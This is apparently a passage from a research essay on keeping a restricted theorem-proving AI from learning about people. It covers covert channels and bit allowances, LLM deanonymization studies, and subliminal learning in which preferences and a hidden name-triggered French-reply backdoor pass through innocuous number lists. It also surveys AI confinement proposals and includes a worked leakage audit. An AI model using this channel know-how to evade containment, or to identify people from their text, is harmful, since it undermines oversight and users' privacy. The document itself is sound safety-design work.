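A restricted AI would add some events that call for re-testing. The developers should test again whenever they change the intermediary program, because a new feature could let through a detail that the old version removed. They should also test again if the AI gains a tool, such as the ability to run code or read a clock. Replacing the AI with a more capable model is harder to deal with. The new model may receive the same inputs, so a limit on the number of bits would still hold, but it may work out much more about people from them.

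## What language models infer from small or innocuous inputs

Developers who cap a restricted AI's inputs in bits need some idea of how much the AI can infer from each bit, which depends largely on what it has already learned.

### The worth of a bit

Capacity limits how far the inputs can narrow down an unknown. Let p be the chance that a receiver's best guess about some fact is right before any message arrives. The receiver then gets b bits, which means one of at most 2ᵇ possible messages. For each of these messages, the chance that it arrives and leads to a correct guess is at most p. Adding up over all the messages gives

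chance of a correct guess afterwards ≤ 2ᵇ × p.

A better receiver can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it. The limit depends on p, which comes from prior knowledge. Suppose a query carries 8 bits about who wrote it. If the AI starts with eight billion equally likely candidates, its chance of picking the author is at most 1 in 31 million. If it starts with a list of the 2,000 specialists who work on the topic, all equally likely, the chance can reach 13%. Identifying the author takes about 33 bits without the list and about 11 with it.

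Prior knowledge also determines what the AI gains from the answer. Once it has the specialist's name, it may recall her employer, her papers and where she studied, none of which came through the query. An AI without this knowledge would learn only which entry on the list she was. Setting any limit in bits, including the small message criterion, therefore requires an assumption about what the receiver already knows.

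### That Alien Message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that a capable mind can infer a great deal from very little input. In the story, people on Earth notice stars brightening and dimming one after another, and realise that the pattern is a binary message. Yudkowsky argued that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers, studying such a message bit by bit, could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. He thought that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading theory, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

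The blogger titotal examined this claim in an essay, and the debate that followed focused on what three frames can show. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. Over that distance the Earth's gravity changes by less than one part in 100 million, far too little for a webcam to record. The frames therefore fit a constant downward acceleration as well as they fit Newton's law or Einstein's.

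The size of an image is only an upper limit on what it reveals about any one question. Defenders of the claim reply that a few images contain megabytes of data, while the laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, but millions of bits about grass and lighting may include none about how gravity varies with distance. A mind that ranks theories by simplicity might still have general relativity on its list, as Yudkowsky said, but mostly because of its prior, and it could have listed the theory before it saw the apple.

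Facts about particular people differ from laws of physics because nobody can derive a mathematician's nationality from general principles. The AI has to get such facts from its inputs, so the limit above applies in full. General facts about people fall in between. An AI that sees users break every long proof into short lemmas might guess that they have limited memories, even if no text mentions memory.

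### Recognising people from what they write

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of whether language models can infer personal attributes from text they are given, as opposed to recalling facts from training. It concluded that models could do this on a larger scale than anyone had managed before, and that anonymising the text did not prevent it. It also warned of chatbots that draw out personal information with harmless-looking questions, which is another reason to stop a restricted AI from asking questions.

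Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, went beyond inferring traits and identified people by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

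In a larger experiment, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. Picking one account from that many takes about 16 bits of information. Their system summarised each user's comments, shortlisted the 100 accounts most similar to a given profile, and had language models reason about which one matched, if any. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, it matched 45% of the profiles. Without the reasoning step, it matched 4.4%. Both versions worked from the same summaries, so the tenfold gain came from using them better.

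More evidence also makes users easier to match. In a third test, the team represented each of 9,781 Reddit users as a list of films they had discussed, with estimated ratings and dates, and tried to match each user's posts in one film forum with their posts in others. At a threshold where 90% of answers were right, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

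Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts probably weren't trying to hide, so the method may succeed less often with more careful users. The method also needs a pool of candidates, which an AI lacks if it has no web access and has never read about people.

Such an AI might still recognise a returning user without knowing who she is. The team split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a one-year gap between them, and mixed the later parts with those of 5,000 other people. At the 99% threshold, the system correctly matched the two parts for about a third of the users. An intermediary program would remove most of the clues it used, but the user's choice of theorems might still serve as a clue, as the choice of films did.

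### Facts that no single document states

A model can still learn a fact that has been removed from every training document. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. A filter that checked one document at a time would have passed every document, because a single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle.

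Three distances fix a point on a map, but a model can name the place only if it has already learned the map. Similarly, an AI trained only on formal proofs might detect that two groups of proofs have different authors, but without any knowledge of mathematicians, it couldn't infer much more about either author.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. It has four steps:

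1. The researchers tell a model, called the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. They have the teacher continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train another copy of the same model, called the student, on 10,000 of these replies. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

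The replication confirmed that students often pick up the teacher's preference, and extended the test to preferences for people. Students based on Qwen, a Chinese model, named Donald Trump in about 78% of their answers after learning from the numbers of a teacher told to admire him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did, and Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less well than numbers.

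An inspector would probably not have noticed anything unusual in the biased teacher's lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary lists. Given one list of each kind, it would have picked out the biased teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

These innocuous-looking inputs can carry a lot of information. A reply of ten numbers, each up to three digits, can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 replies can carry a million. Choosing one animal out of ten takes only 3.3 bits. When the teacher could use only single digits, which cuts the total to about 330,000 bits, the effect grew stronger for every animal except the panda. The team had expected it to weaken. A cap on the amount of training data would have to be impractically low to prevent this kind of transfer.

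### Why a copy learns more than a stranger

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Let θ be those weights and θ + d the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait, with d small. On any training example, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. How far this moves the student towards the teacher depends on

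dᵀ(JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the example is about.

This argument covers only the first step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and attributes the effect there to an alignment that persists. The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the panda-loving teacher only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) accounts for this case by treating the instruction as a push in a fixed direction on the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. Traits that researchers could not induce by adding such a push directly, including a love of raccoons, did not transfer through training either. The directions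 also depend partly on the model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for it in thousands of training runs with small models and found some. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the typical size of the increase among them.

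| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

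So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. Part of the signal was also simpler than the theories suggest. Lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and were otherwise random, kept 40 to 92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5 to 36% in another.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it does. In their tests, the effect peaked at an intermediate add-on size and vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to the choice of learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-on produced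 the strongest effect. A student with that add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

Full training transferred preferences in some of the small models that Tang and colleagues tested, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues found, however, that full training needs far more data. Keeping a model close to its original weights may not protect it, since several ways of doing so strengthened the transfer.

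Nief and colleagues also found that, in one setting, a student named the wolf about 50% of the time if the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, but only 13% of the time if the test had no instructions. Its rate before training was 9%. An auditor who tested the student without those instructions could easily have missed the preference.

### Skills and hidden triggers

A liking for wolves is a simple trait that a model can already express. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether unrelated text could also pass on information that a student model couldn't already have. They generated a random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples of its behaviour. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday requests. The team removed any text containing digits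 or terms related to the task, and trained a student on the rest.

The student learned part of the function. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a linear formula fitted to the true examples. Adding a tuned vector to the model's internal activations worked as well as the student on familiar inputs but much worse on inputs outside the usual range, so the student seems to have learned more than a single direction.

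This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each point in the text. A student that saw only the tokens the teacher had chosen learned to answer with four numbers, but explained none of the variation. An auditor who counted only the characters in the training text would badly underestimate how much this channel carries, because most of the information is in probabilities that the text doesn't show.

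Some skills passed from a teacher model to a student model through word choice alone. A student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%. The student could already count letters a little, so the training data may have had to supply less information.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists and probabilities. The student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. A developer who tested this student without thinking of names would have seen nothing unusual.

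### Keeping a subject out of the training data

The evidence that developers can keep a model ignorant of something is better when they remove a whole subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter searched for listed terms and discarded about 8% of the documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of the missing knowledge, and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

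The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, with about 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

A much smaller input was enough when the researchers put it in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An abstract of 1,500 characters contains at most 12,000 bits. A model therefore doesn't have to know a subject to use one fact about it, and an AI without stored knowledge of people might still use a page well if someone pastes it in by mistake. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the abstracts, but it stopped working once the researchers also retrained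 the models on the subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, and the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions without doing worse in other subjects.

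No filter catches everything, and Rathi and Radford note that a model that learns efficiently might pick up a subject from a few examples that slip through. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray quotations in its English training documents. Filtering worked better on larger models in their tests, but it could still be less effective on a future model that needs fewer examples.

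Developers can filter medicine out of training data because most documents hardly mention it. A similar filter for human behaviour would leave very little text, because nearly everything people write reveals something about people. An AI meant to know almost nothing about people would probably have to learn from something like machine-generated formal mathematics.

### Models that have read no human text

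Nearly all the models in these experiments had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which matters most for the results on identifying people. A model can't recognise a nurse from her complaints about night shifts unless it has learned something about nurses. The high success rates therefore don't apply to an AI trained only on formal mathematics, although such an AI might still link queries by their mathematical content.

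The biology models could use a pasted abstract because they could already read English. An AI that had never seen English would learn much less from a page about somebody's colleague, at least at first. But if it keeps learning from its inputs, each page makes the next one easier to read, so it learns more from each bit as it uses up its allowance. None of these experiments measured how much text such an AI would need before it could understand the page.

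Subliminal learning doesn't require human text, since it also occurs in a network that recognises handwritten digits. But a language model does seem to need some training before it can pick up a preference. In one set of tests by Tang and colleagues, fully trained teachers passed on almost nothing to students that had completed only 2,000 of their 143,000 steps of initial training, though they did influence more advanced students. A model at that early stage is poor at everything, however, so the result doesn't show that an expert theorem prover trained without human text would be equally resistant.

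This effect would most likely reach a restricted AI through its training data. Developers who run short of formal proofs might have a general-purpose model write more, and that model will have been trained on a lot of text about people. The experiments suggest starting the restricted AI from random weights instead of a copy of that model, and training it on finished proofs rather than on the model's probabilities. Developers could also rewrite each proof in a standard form, which would remove many of the arbitrary choices that might carry a trait. They would still have to test the result, because limiting the teachers to single digits also left them fewer choices, yet mostly made the transfer stronger.

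## A worked leakage audit of a theorem-proving AI

This audit examines a hypothetical AI prover that receives 1,000 mathematical problems a day and returns proofs. Most of the figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. Mathematicians at several universities type their requests in English, using up to 2,000 characters each. An intermediary program passes every request to the prover as soon as it arrives. A proof checker tests each formal proof mechanically, and the mathematician then accepts or rejects it. The developers occasionally retrain the prover on its past work.

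### The policy and the matrix

The developers want the prover to learn nothing about the people who run or use it beyond the mathematics they send. They write this as two rules:

- If two situations call for the same formal statements, the prover must observe the same thing in both.
- The choice of statements, and anything else the developers can't hide, counts against a total allowance of bits.

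The first rule is the release policy described earlier. It doesn't limit what the statements themselves reveal, so the developers also need the second rule.

To find the channels, the developers draw up a small shared resource matrix. It has five operations:

- **Submit:** a person sends a request and sets its priority.
- **Judge:** a person accepts or rejects a proof.
- **Retrain:** the developers train the prover on past problems and accepted proofs.
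- **Start:** the prover begins work on a problem.
- **Finish:** the prover hands in a proof and gets a response.

As before, R means that an operation reads an attribute and M that it modifies it.

| Attribute | Submit | Judge | Retrain | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | M | | R | R | |
| Wording | M | | R | R | |
| Arrival time | M | | | R | |
| Accept or reject signal | | M | R | R (added in the next step) | R |
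| Error messages | M | | | | R |
| Computing time granted | M | | | R | |
| Training data | | | M | R | |

Error messages are in the Submit column because they may quote the name of a file the user uploaded. Computing time is there because urgent requests get more of it.

Taking the transitive closure adds one entry. The prover starts each problem with weights that depend on its training data, and the developers choose that data partly by which proofs people accepted. A verdict given in March can therefore affect the prover in April, even if the developers have stopped showing it verdicts. An auditor who looked only at the responses to finished proofs would miss this path.

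In every row, a person can modify the attribute and the prover can read it, so all seven are channels.

### The worst case for one day

For each channel, the developers count how many different things the prover could receive in a day and take the base-2 logarithm.

For the arrival times, suppose the prover's clock shows whole seconds and at most one request arrives in each second. A day's pattern is then a choice of 1,000 seconds out of 86,400, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible patterns is about 7,900 bits. For the error messages, assume 16 possible responses, including "no error". For computing time, assume four priority levels.

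| Channel | Bits per problem | Bits per day | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, 2,000 characters at 8 bits each | 16,000 | 16,000,000 | 185 |
| The same text at 1 bit per character | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 23 |
| Choice from a catalogue of 1,024 problems, if it replaces the text | 10 | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| Arrival time | 7.9 | 7,900 | 0.09 |
| Error messages | 4 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| Computing time granted | 2 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
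| Accept or reject signal | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Training data is missing from the table because it arrives in large batches, and a daily figure would say little about it.

With free text, the total is about 16 million bits a day, and the text accounts for more than 99.9% of it. The text channel exceeds 100 bits per second, the rate the Orange Book classed as high. A catalogue would reduce the problem-choice channel to just above 0.1 bits per second, the threshold for auditing. The last four channels are below that threshold, so the guideline would not have recommended recording their use.

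Yet 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Five characters of text can carry that many. If the problems come at even intervals, four choices from the catalogue can carry 33 bits in under six minutes, and the accept or reject signals can do so in 48 minutes. These times apply to a sender who is trying to identify someone, and ordinary users would normally reveal much less.

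Most of the figures are upper bounds, but each depends on an assumption that the developers have to enforce. The bound of 7,900 bits for arrival times holds only if the prover can't measure time more finely than a second. If its clock shows milliseconds, and at most one request arrives in each millisecond, the bound rises to about 17,800 bits. The bound of 16 million bits for text holds only if the intermediary cuts off each text at 2,000 characters.

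The 23 bits per second is an estimate, not an upper bound. English prose is predictable, so a reader who knows the language well gains only about one bit from each character. But a sender need not write ordinary English, and random-looking characters could carry eight times as much. The developers can use the estimate to describe typical traffic, but not to show that they have kept within a limit.

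### Four bits for each copy

To choose an allowance, the developers have to decide what the prover must not be able to work out. Suppose their main concern is that it might identify the person behind a set of requests, and they assume it already has a list of 2,000 specialists who are all equally likely. By the limit on guessing given earlier, its chance of being right after b bits is at most

2ᵇ / 2,000.

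The developers want to keep this chance below 1%. Four bits give a chance of 0.8% and five would give 1.6%, so the allowance is four bits.

The 4-bit limit applies to the whole working life of one copy of the prover, which the developers set at 30 days. They then delete the copy and start a new one from the original saved file. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion specifies the longest tolerable message, a time and a fidelity. The developers use 4 bits and 30 days for the first two, and leave out fidelity because a garbled message can still improve a guess.

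A rate limit could not replace this allowance. At 0.1 bits per second, the prover could receive 259,200 bits in 30 days, enough to single out more than 7,800 people. The accept or reject signals run at about a ninth of that rate, but the first four verdicts would use up the allowance. Even under a much lower limit, such as four bits per 30 days, a copy that was never replaced would receive 33 bits in about eight months without breaking the limit.

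Deleting the copy keeps the total from growing. AI safety researchers have proposed something similar for a different reason. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, discuss "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and treat mathematical software as a primitive, specialised kind. Their list of known ways to control a very capable oracle includes resetting it after each question, so that it can't manipulate its users over a long series of answers. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* examines a version proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the oracle can only answer yes or no. For the theorem prover, a reset also erases whatever the copy has learned about people. The reset works only if the developers don't retrain the saved file on the old copy's problems and verdicts, so they have to give up that way of improving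 the prover.

### Closing the channels

**Formal notation.** The developers first stop passing English text to the prover. Instead, a program on a separate machine translates each request into a formal statement. This removes the wording, but a formal statement of 500 characters can still carry 4,000 bits if users can write whatever they like. The developers therefore fix a catalogue of 1,024 statements, and the program sends only a catalogue number. This cuts the channel's capacity from 16 million bits a day to 10,000.

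Translation into a formal statement can also introduce errors. According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture on a widely used proof language, a proof assistant can't guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician meant, so she may get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Normally the prover could ask her what she meant, but here she has to clarify that before the statement enters the catalogue.

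**Fixed release times.** The intermediary collects the day's requests and releases them together at midnight, which cuts the 7,900 bits for arrival times to zero. It can also remove duplicates and sort the batch by catalogue number. If 1,000 different problems are wanted, the prover then learns only which 24 are missing, and

log₂ (number of ways to choose 24 items from 1,024) ≈ 161 bits.

Nearly all of the 10,000 bits were in the order of the problems and in possible repeats. Sorting removes those bits with little drawback except that users wait until midnight.

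To remove the remaining 161 bits, the intermediary submits all 1,024 problems every day, whether or not anyone wants them. When users want 1,000 of them, this adds 24 problems, or 2.4% more work. When users want only ten, the prover does about a hundred times as much work as necessary. But sending only those ten, in sorted order, would reveal about 78 bits, nearly twenty times the allowance.

For a single request, the intermediary can compromise by dividing the catalogue into fixed blocks and submitting the whole block that contains the problem. With blocks of 32 problems, the prover does 32 times the work and learns only which of the 32 blocks contains the problem, which is 5 bits instead of 10. Doubling the block size doubles the work and removes one more bit.

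In practice, the work would decrease over time, because each theorem needs to be proved only once. The intermediary can store finished proofs, answer later requests from the store, and resubmit only the problems that are still unsolved. The proof checker decides which problems those are, so the AI can't infer anything about what users want from how the list shrinks.

Every problem gets the same time limit, which eliminates the 2,000 bits for priorities. Error messages come only from a fixed version of the proof checker and contain no file names or other details from users. They depend only on the statement and the prover's own proof, so the prover can't learn anything about people from them.

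**One pooled report.** The same reasoning applies to verdicts on whether a proof is correct, which the checker can give without revealing anything. People's verdicts are still useful for other qualities, such as readability. The developers could report only the number of proofs people accepted each day, which is between 0 and 1,024 and so carries about 10 bits. The rate is only 0.00012 bits per second, but a single report exceeds the allowance of 4 bits, and 30 reports would carry 300. The developers decide instead to give each copy one report in its lifetime, with a single grade for the proofs as a whole. The grade is one of 16, so it carries 4 bits.

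| Channel | Before (bits per day) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and choice of problem | 16,000,000 | 0 |
| Arrival time | 7,900 | 0 |
| Error messages | 4,000 | 0 |
| Computing time granted | 2,000 | 0 |
| Accept or reject signal | 1,000 | 4 bits in 30 days |

Over 30 days, the upper bound falls from about 480 million bits to four.

The zeros assume that the intermediary never makes a mistake. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), which studies how messages between AI agents leak private information, proves a limit for when it does. Let K be the number of possible messages and ε the probability that a message differs from the one the task dictates. Given the task, the message reveals at most

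h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) bits,

where h₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). If ε is zero, so is the leak.

Here the task is the next item on the fixed schedule, and K is 1,024. If the intermediary sends the wrong item 1% of the time, each problem can reveal up to 0.18 bits, or about 185 bits a day for the full catalogue. The errors could leak that much only if they depended on some fact about users, which could happen if a bug were triggered by what people typed. With one error in a million, the limit is just under 1 bit in 30 days. The developers could stay within the allowance by cutting the report to eight grades, or 3 bits.

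### The catalogue and the training data

The four bits cover only what happens after the prover starts work. Before that, the developers give it a catalogue and training data, and it could easily learn more about people from these than from all the daily traffic.

The catalogue's 1,024 statements, at 500 characters each, amount to about 4 million bits. Much of that information may not be new to the prover. If the developers pick the statements from a public collection of a million that it has already seen, their choice reveals at most about 11,600 bits, which is still almost 3,000 times the allowance. Revising the catalogue every month would reveal an average of nearly 390 bits a day, more than the sorted requests did before the developers started submitting the whole catalogue.

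The developers could instead draw the catalogue at random from the collection. A random draw reveals nothing about current users, but it has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any particular theorem they want. The collection as a whole would still show which questions mathematicians have found worth stating.

Training data can carry much more. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which describes language models that update their own weights, calculates the most information that one update could write to such a model. The model has 1.409 billion adjustable weights, and an update can write 4 bits to each, so it can carry at most about 5.6 billion bits. That is as much as the prover's unrestricted text channel could carry in almost a year. The paper does not claim that any training method could reach this limit, but a limit this large would not help an auditor show that training had passed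 on only four bits about people.

The developers therefore treat both as one-time transfers, outside the allowance, and control where the material comes from instead of how much there is. Because of the results on subliminal learning, they start from random weights and train the prover on formal mathematics that a program has generated by published rules, not on a general-purpose model's proofs. If they can't establish where some of the data came from, they should assume that the prover knows whatever it could have learned from that data. They may then need to raise the starting probability above 1 in 2,000 and lower the allowance.

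### Records and new tests

One of the four objectives that the National Computer Security Center set for covert channel analysis was to produce evidence that the developers had handled every channel according to the policy. For the prover, most of this evidence would come from the intermediary's log, which should contain:

- everything that the prover received, byte for byte, with the time of delivery;
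- the version of the catalogue and the method of choosing it;
- the version of the proof checker and the time limit in force;
- every restart, late release and missing problem; and
- each pooled report, with a running total of the bits used.

The remedies make this log unusually easy to audit. Apart from the pooled report, everything the prover should receive depends only on the catalogue, the schedule and the prover's own proofs, so an auditor can predict it. Any other difference between the log and the prediction is a possible leak, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether it looks like a message. Making that judgement was a serious difficulty in auditing multilevel systems.

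The developers can also test the intermediary before they connect it to the prover. They feed it two very different sets of requests, say one from a busy group in Tokyo and one from a single student in Paris, and check that the outputs match in content and timing. Any mismatch proves that something gets through, but the test can't rule out leaks with requests they didn't try.

They should repeat this test when they revise the catalogue or update the proof checker, because a new checker may word its errors differently. They should also repeat it after a late release. For example, if the intermediary needs longer to translate many requests, the midnight batch may slip by a few seconds on busy days, and the prover's clock would show the delay. If a copy exceeds its allowance, the developers should delete it at once, before they look for the cause.

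### Other proposals that count bits

Researchers who wanted to confine a powerful AI have mostly limited its output. Yampolskiy set out a confinement protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides about testing AI systems of unknown ability, cites that paper for the strictest possible policy, which is to ask the AI a few multiple-choice questions. With only a few bits of output, the AI has no room to hide a message or a trick. The slides list this among the expensive strategies.

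In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described a version called the low-bandwidth Oracle. Its designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the AI, and allow only shorter answers from a fixed list. The arithmetic resembles the prover's allowance, but it limits what the AI tells people rather than what it learns. The design doesn't restrict what the Oracle knows about people and even benefits from such knowledge, because Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently clever Oracle could deduce what its users want without being told. A restricted AI would be poorly suited to questions that depend on such deduction.

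In their containment guidelines, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) discuss withholding sensitive information from the AI. The strictest containment they describe would require a guarantee that the inputs reveal nothing significant about the outside world, but they don't express this requirement in bits.

The closest published attempt to do so seems to be a system for running AI agents at Amazon, described in *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). In one example, an agent handles bug reports on web pages that anyone can edit, so a page might contain malicious instructions. Only a separate model, with no access to anything else, reads the page, and a program reduces that model's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the agent, as long as the timing and any failures reveal nothing more. The prover's catalogue works the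 same way, with 1,024 options instead of three.

Eisenach and colleagues also outline a way to keep a running total, though they haven't built it. Each agent would have a counter for every kind of sensitive information, such as payroll data. The counter goes up whenever the agent reads information of that kind and never goes down. A choice among N options counts as log₂ N bits, and an input that matches no rule counts at its full size as non-public information. The agent can then leak no more than the amount it has read or the amount it has sent, whichever is smaller. For example, if it holds 64 bytes of secrets and sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it has leaked at most 64 bytes.

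These counters are meant to limit what an agent can later disclose. But if "facts about people" were one of the kinds of information, its counter would do the same job as the prover's allowance. The rule for unrecognised inputs would also suit the prover well, because a gap in the developers' list would produce a large charge instead of none. Neither this design nor the earlier ones establish how many bits about people would be too many.

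### Objections

**The list may be incomplete.** The allowance covers only the channels in the matrix, and it is so small that a forgotten channel carrying one bit a day would use it up in four days. For example, if the same machine handles the users' requests, the prover might learn something about them by detecting how busy its processor is. The matrix has no row for this channel, and the byte-for-byte log would not show it. Separate machines would remove it, and comparing outputs under different sets of requests might reveal others. The claim of four bits is still much less certain than the arithmetic behind it, so the developers should describe it as a limit on the known channels.

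**Some bits reveal more than others.** The allowance came from the problem of identifying one specialist among 2,000, but a single bit can settle a yes-or-no fact. Proctor and Neumann argued that if such an answer is enough to do harm, either it must stop being secret within a split second or every channel must be extremely slow. The prover's pooled report could reveal four such facts to a copy that knew how to interpret it. The developers can reduce this risk by fixing in advance what the grades mean and having a program calculate the grade from the number of acceptances. The report then shows roughly how satisfied people were, and they can't use it to pass on anything else. If even that reveals too much, the developers have to drop the report.

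**The channels may be correlated.** The prover's totals still hold as upper bounds when outputs leak only in combination, as in Browne's example, because they count possible inputs rather than measured effects. If one channel has 16 possible values and another has 4, the prover can receive at most 64 combinations, or 4 + 2 = 6 bits, however the two are related. Applied to Browne's three outputs, this method gives 3 bits per tick, which is a safe upper bound but about ten times the real leak.

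Correlation between different copies' reports does matter. If the developers run ten copies and give each a different report, the copies receive up to 40 bits in total. If they found a way to share this information, they could single out anyone in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of the same problem with outputs. Suppose five bits is the longest answer that is certainly safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. Asking one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five would produce a ten-bit message that nobody had shown to be safe. Copies of the prover that might communicate should therefore share a single allowance, which the developers can arrange by giving them all the same report.

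**The prover may not be useful enough.** *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that a machine kept from all information about the real world can't help with any real-world problem. A theorem prover avoids part of this difficulty, because a proof in number theory doesn't depend on current events. But the mathematicians can't explain what they are looking for, ask for a simpler proof or mark anything as urgent.

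Users also can't ask about anything new. A new conjecture will probably not be in the catalogue, and adding it could reveal up to 4,000 bits, a thousand times the allowance. Research mathematics consists largely of such questions, so the audited system would mainly suit large collections of problems written down long before.

The developers could offer a disposable copy for new conjectures. It would receive one formal statement, return a proof and then be deleted, and no other copy would see the statement. The copy would be well over the four-bit limit, but it would know nothing about any other request and would have no later chance to use what it had inferred. It could affect people only through the proof, which the intermediary could rewrite in a standard form, or withhold, telling the mathematician only that the checker had accepted it. Whether this is safe enough depends on how much one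 statement reveals to a prover that has never read about people, and no experiment has measured that.
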